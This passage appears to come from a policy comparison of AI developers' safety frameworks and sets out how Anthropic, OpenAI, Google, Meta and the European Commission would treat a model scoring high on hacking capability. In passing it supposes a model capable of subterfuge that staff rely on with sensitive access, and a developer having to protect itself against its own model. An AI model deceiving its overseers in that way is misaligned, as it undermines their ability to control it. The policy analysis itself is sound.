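| Anthropic | No cyber threshold to cross | No cyber threshold to cross |
| European Commission | Acceptable cyber risk and acceptable overall risk, or more safeguards | The same decision covers development and use |

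OpenAI, Google and Meta would all have to act on the one high score, regardless of the low scores. They would differ mainly on internal use, where Google requires no safeguards against misuse but OpenAI may have to protect itself against the model.

Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover every publicly deployed model, but they are required to discuss only the four threats in its policy. Anthropic could add hacking as a fifth. If the model were significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of it without waiting for the next report. And if the model were capable of subterfuge, and staff relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems, its hacking skill could count towards the misalignment threshold.

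Anthropic might still release the model only with safeguards. It handles other dangers through its usage policy, and it covers legal requirements beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents. An auditor would have to look in both places for any duty that a high hacking score triggers.
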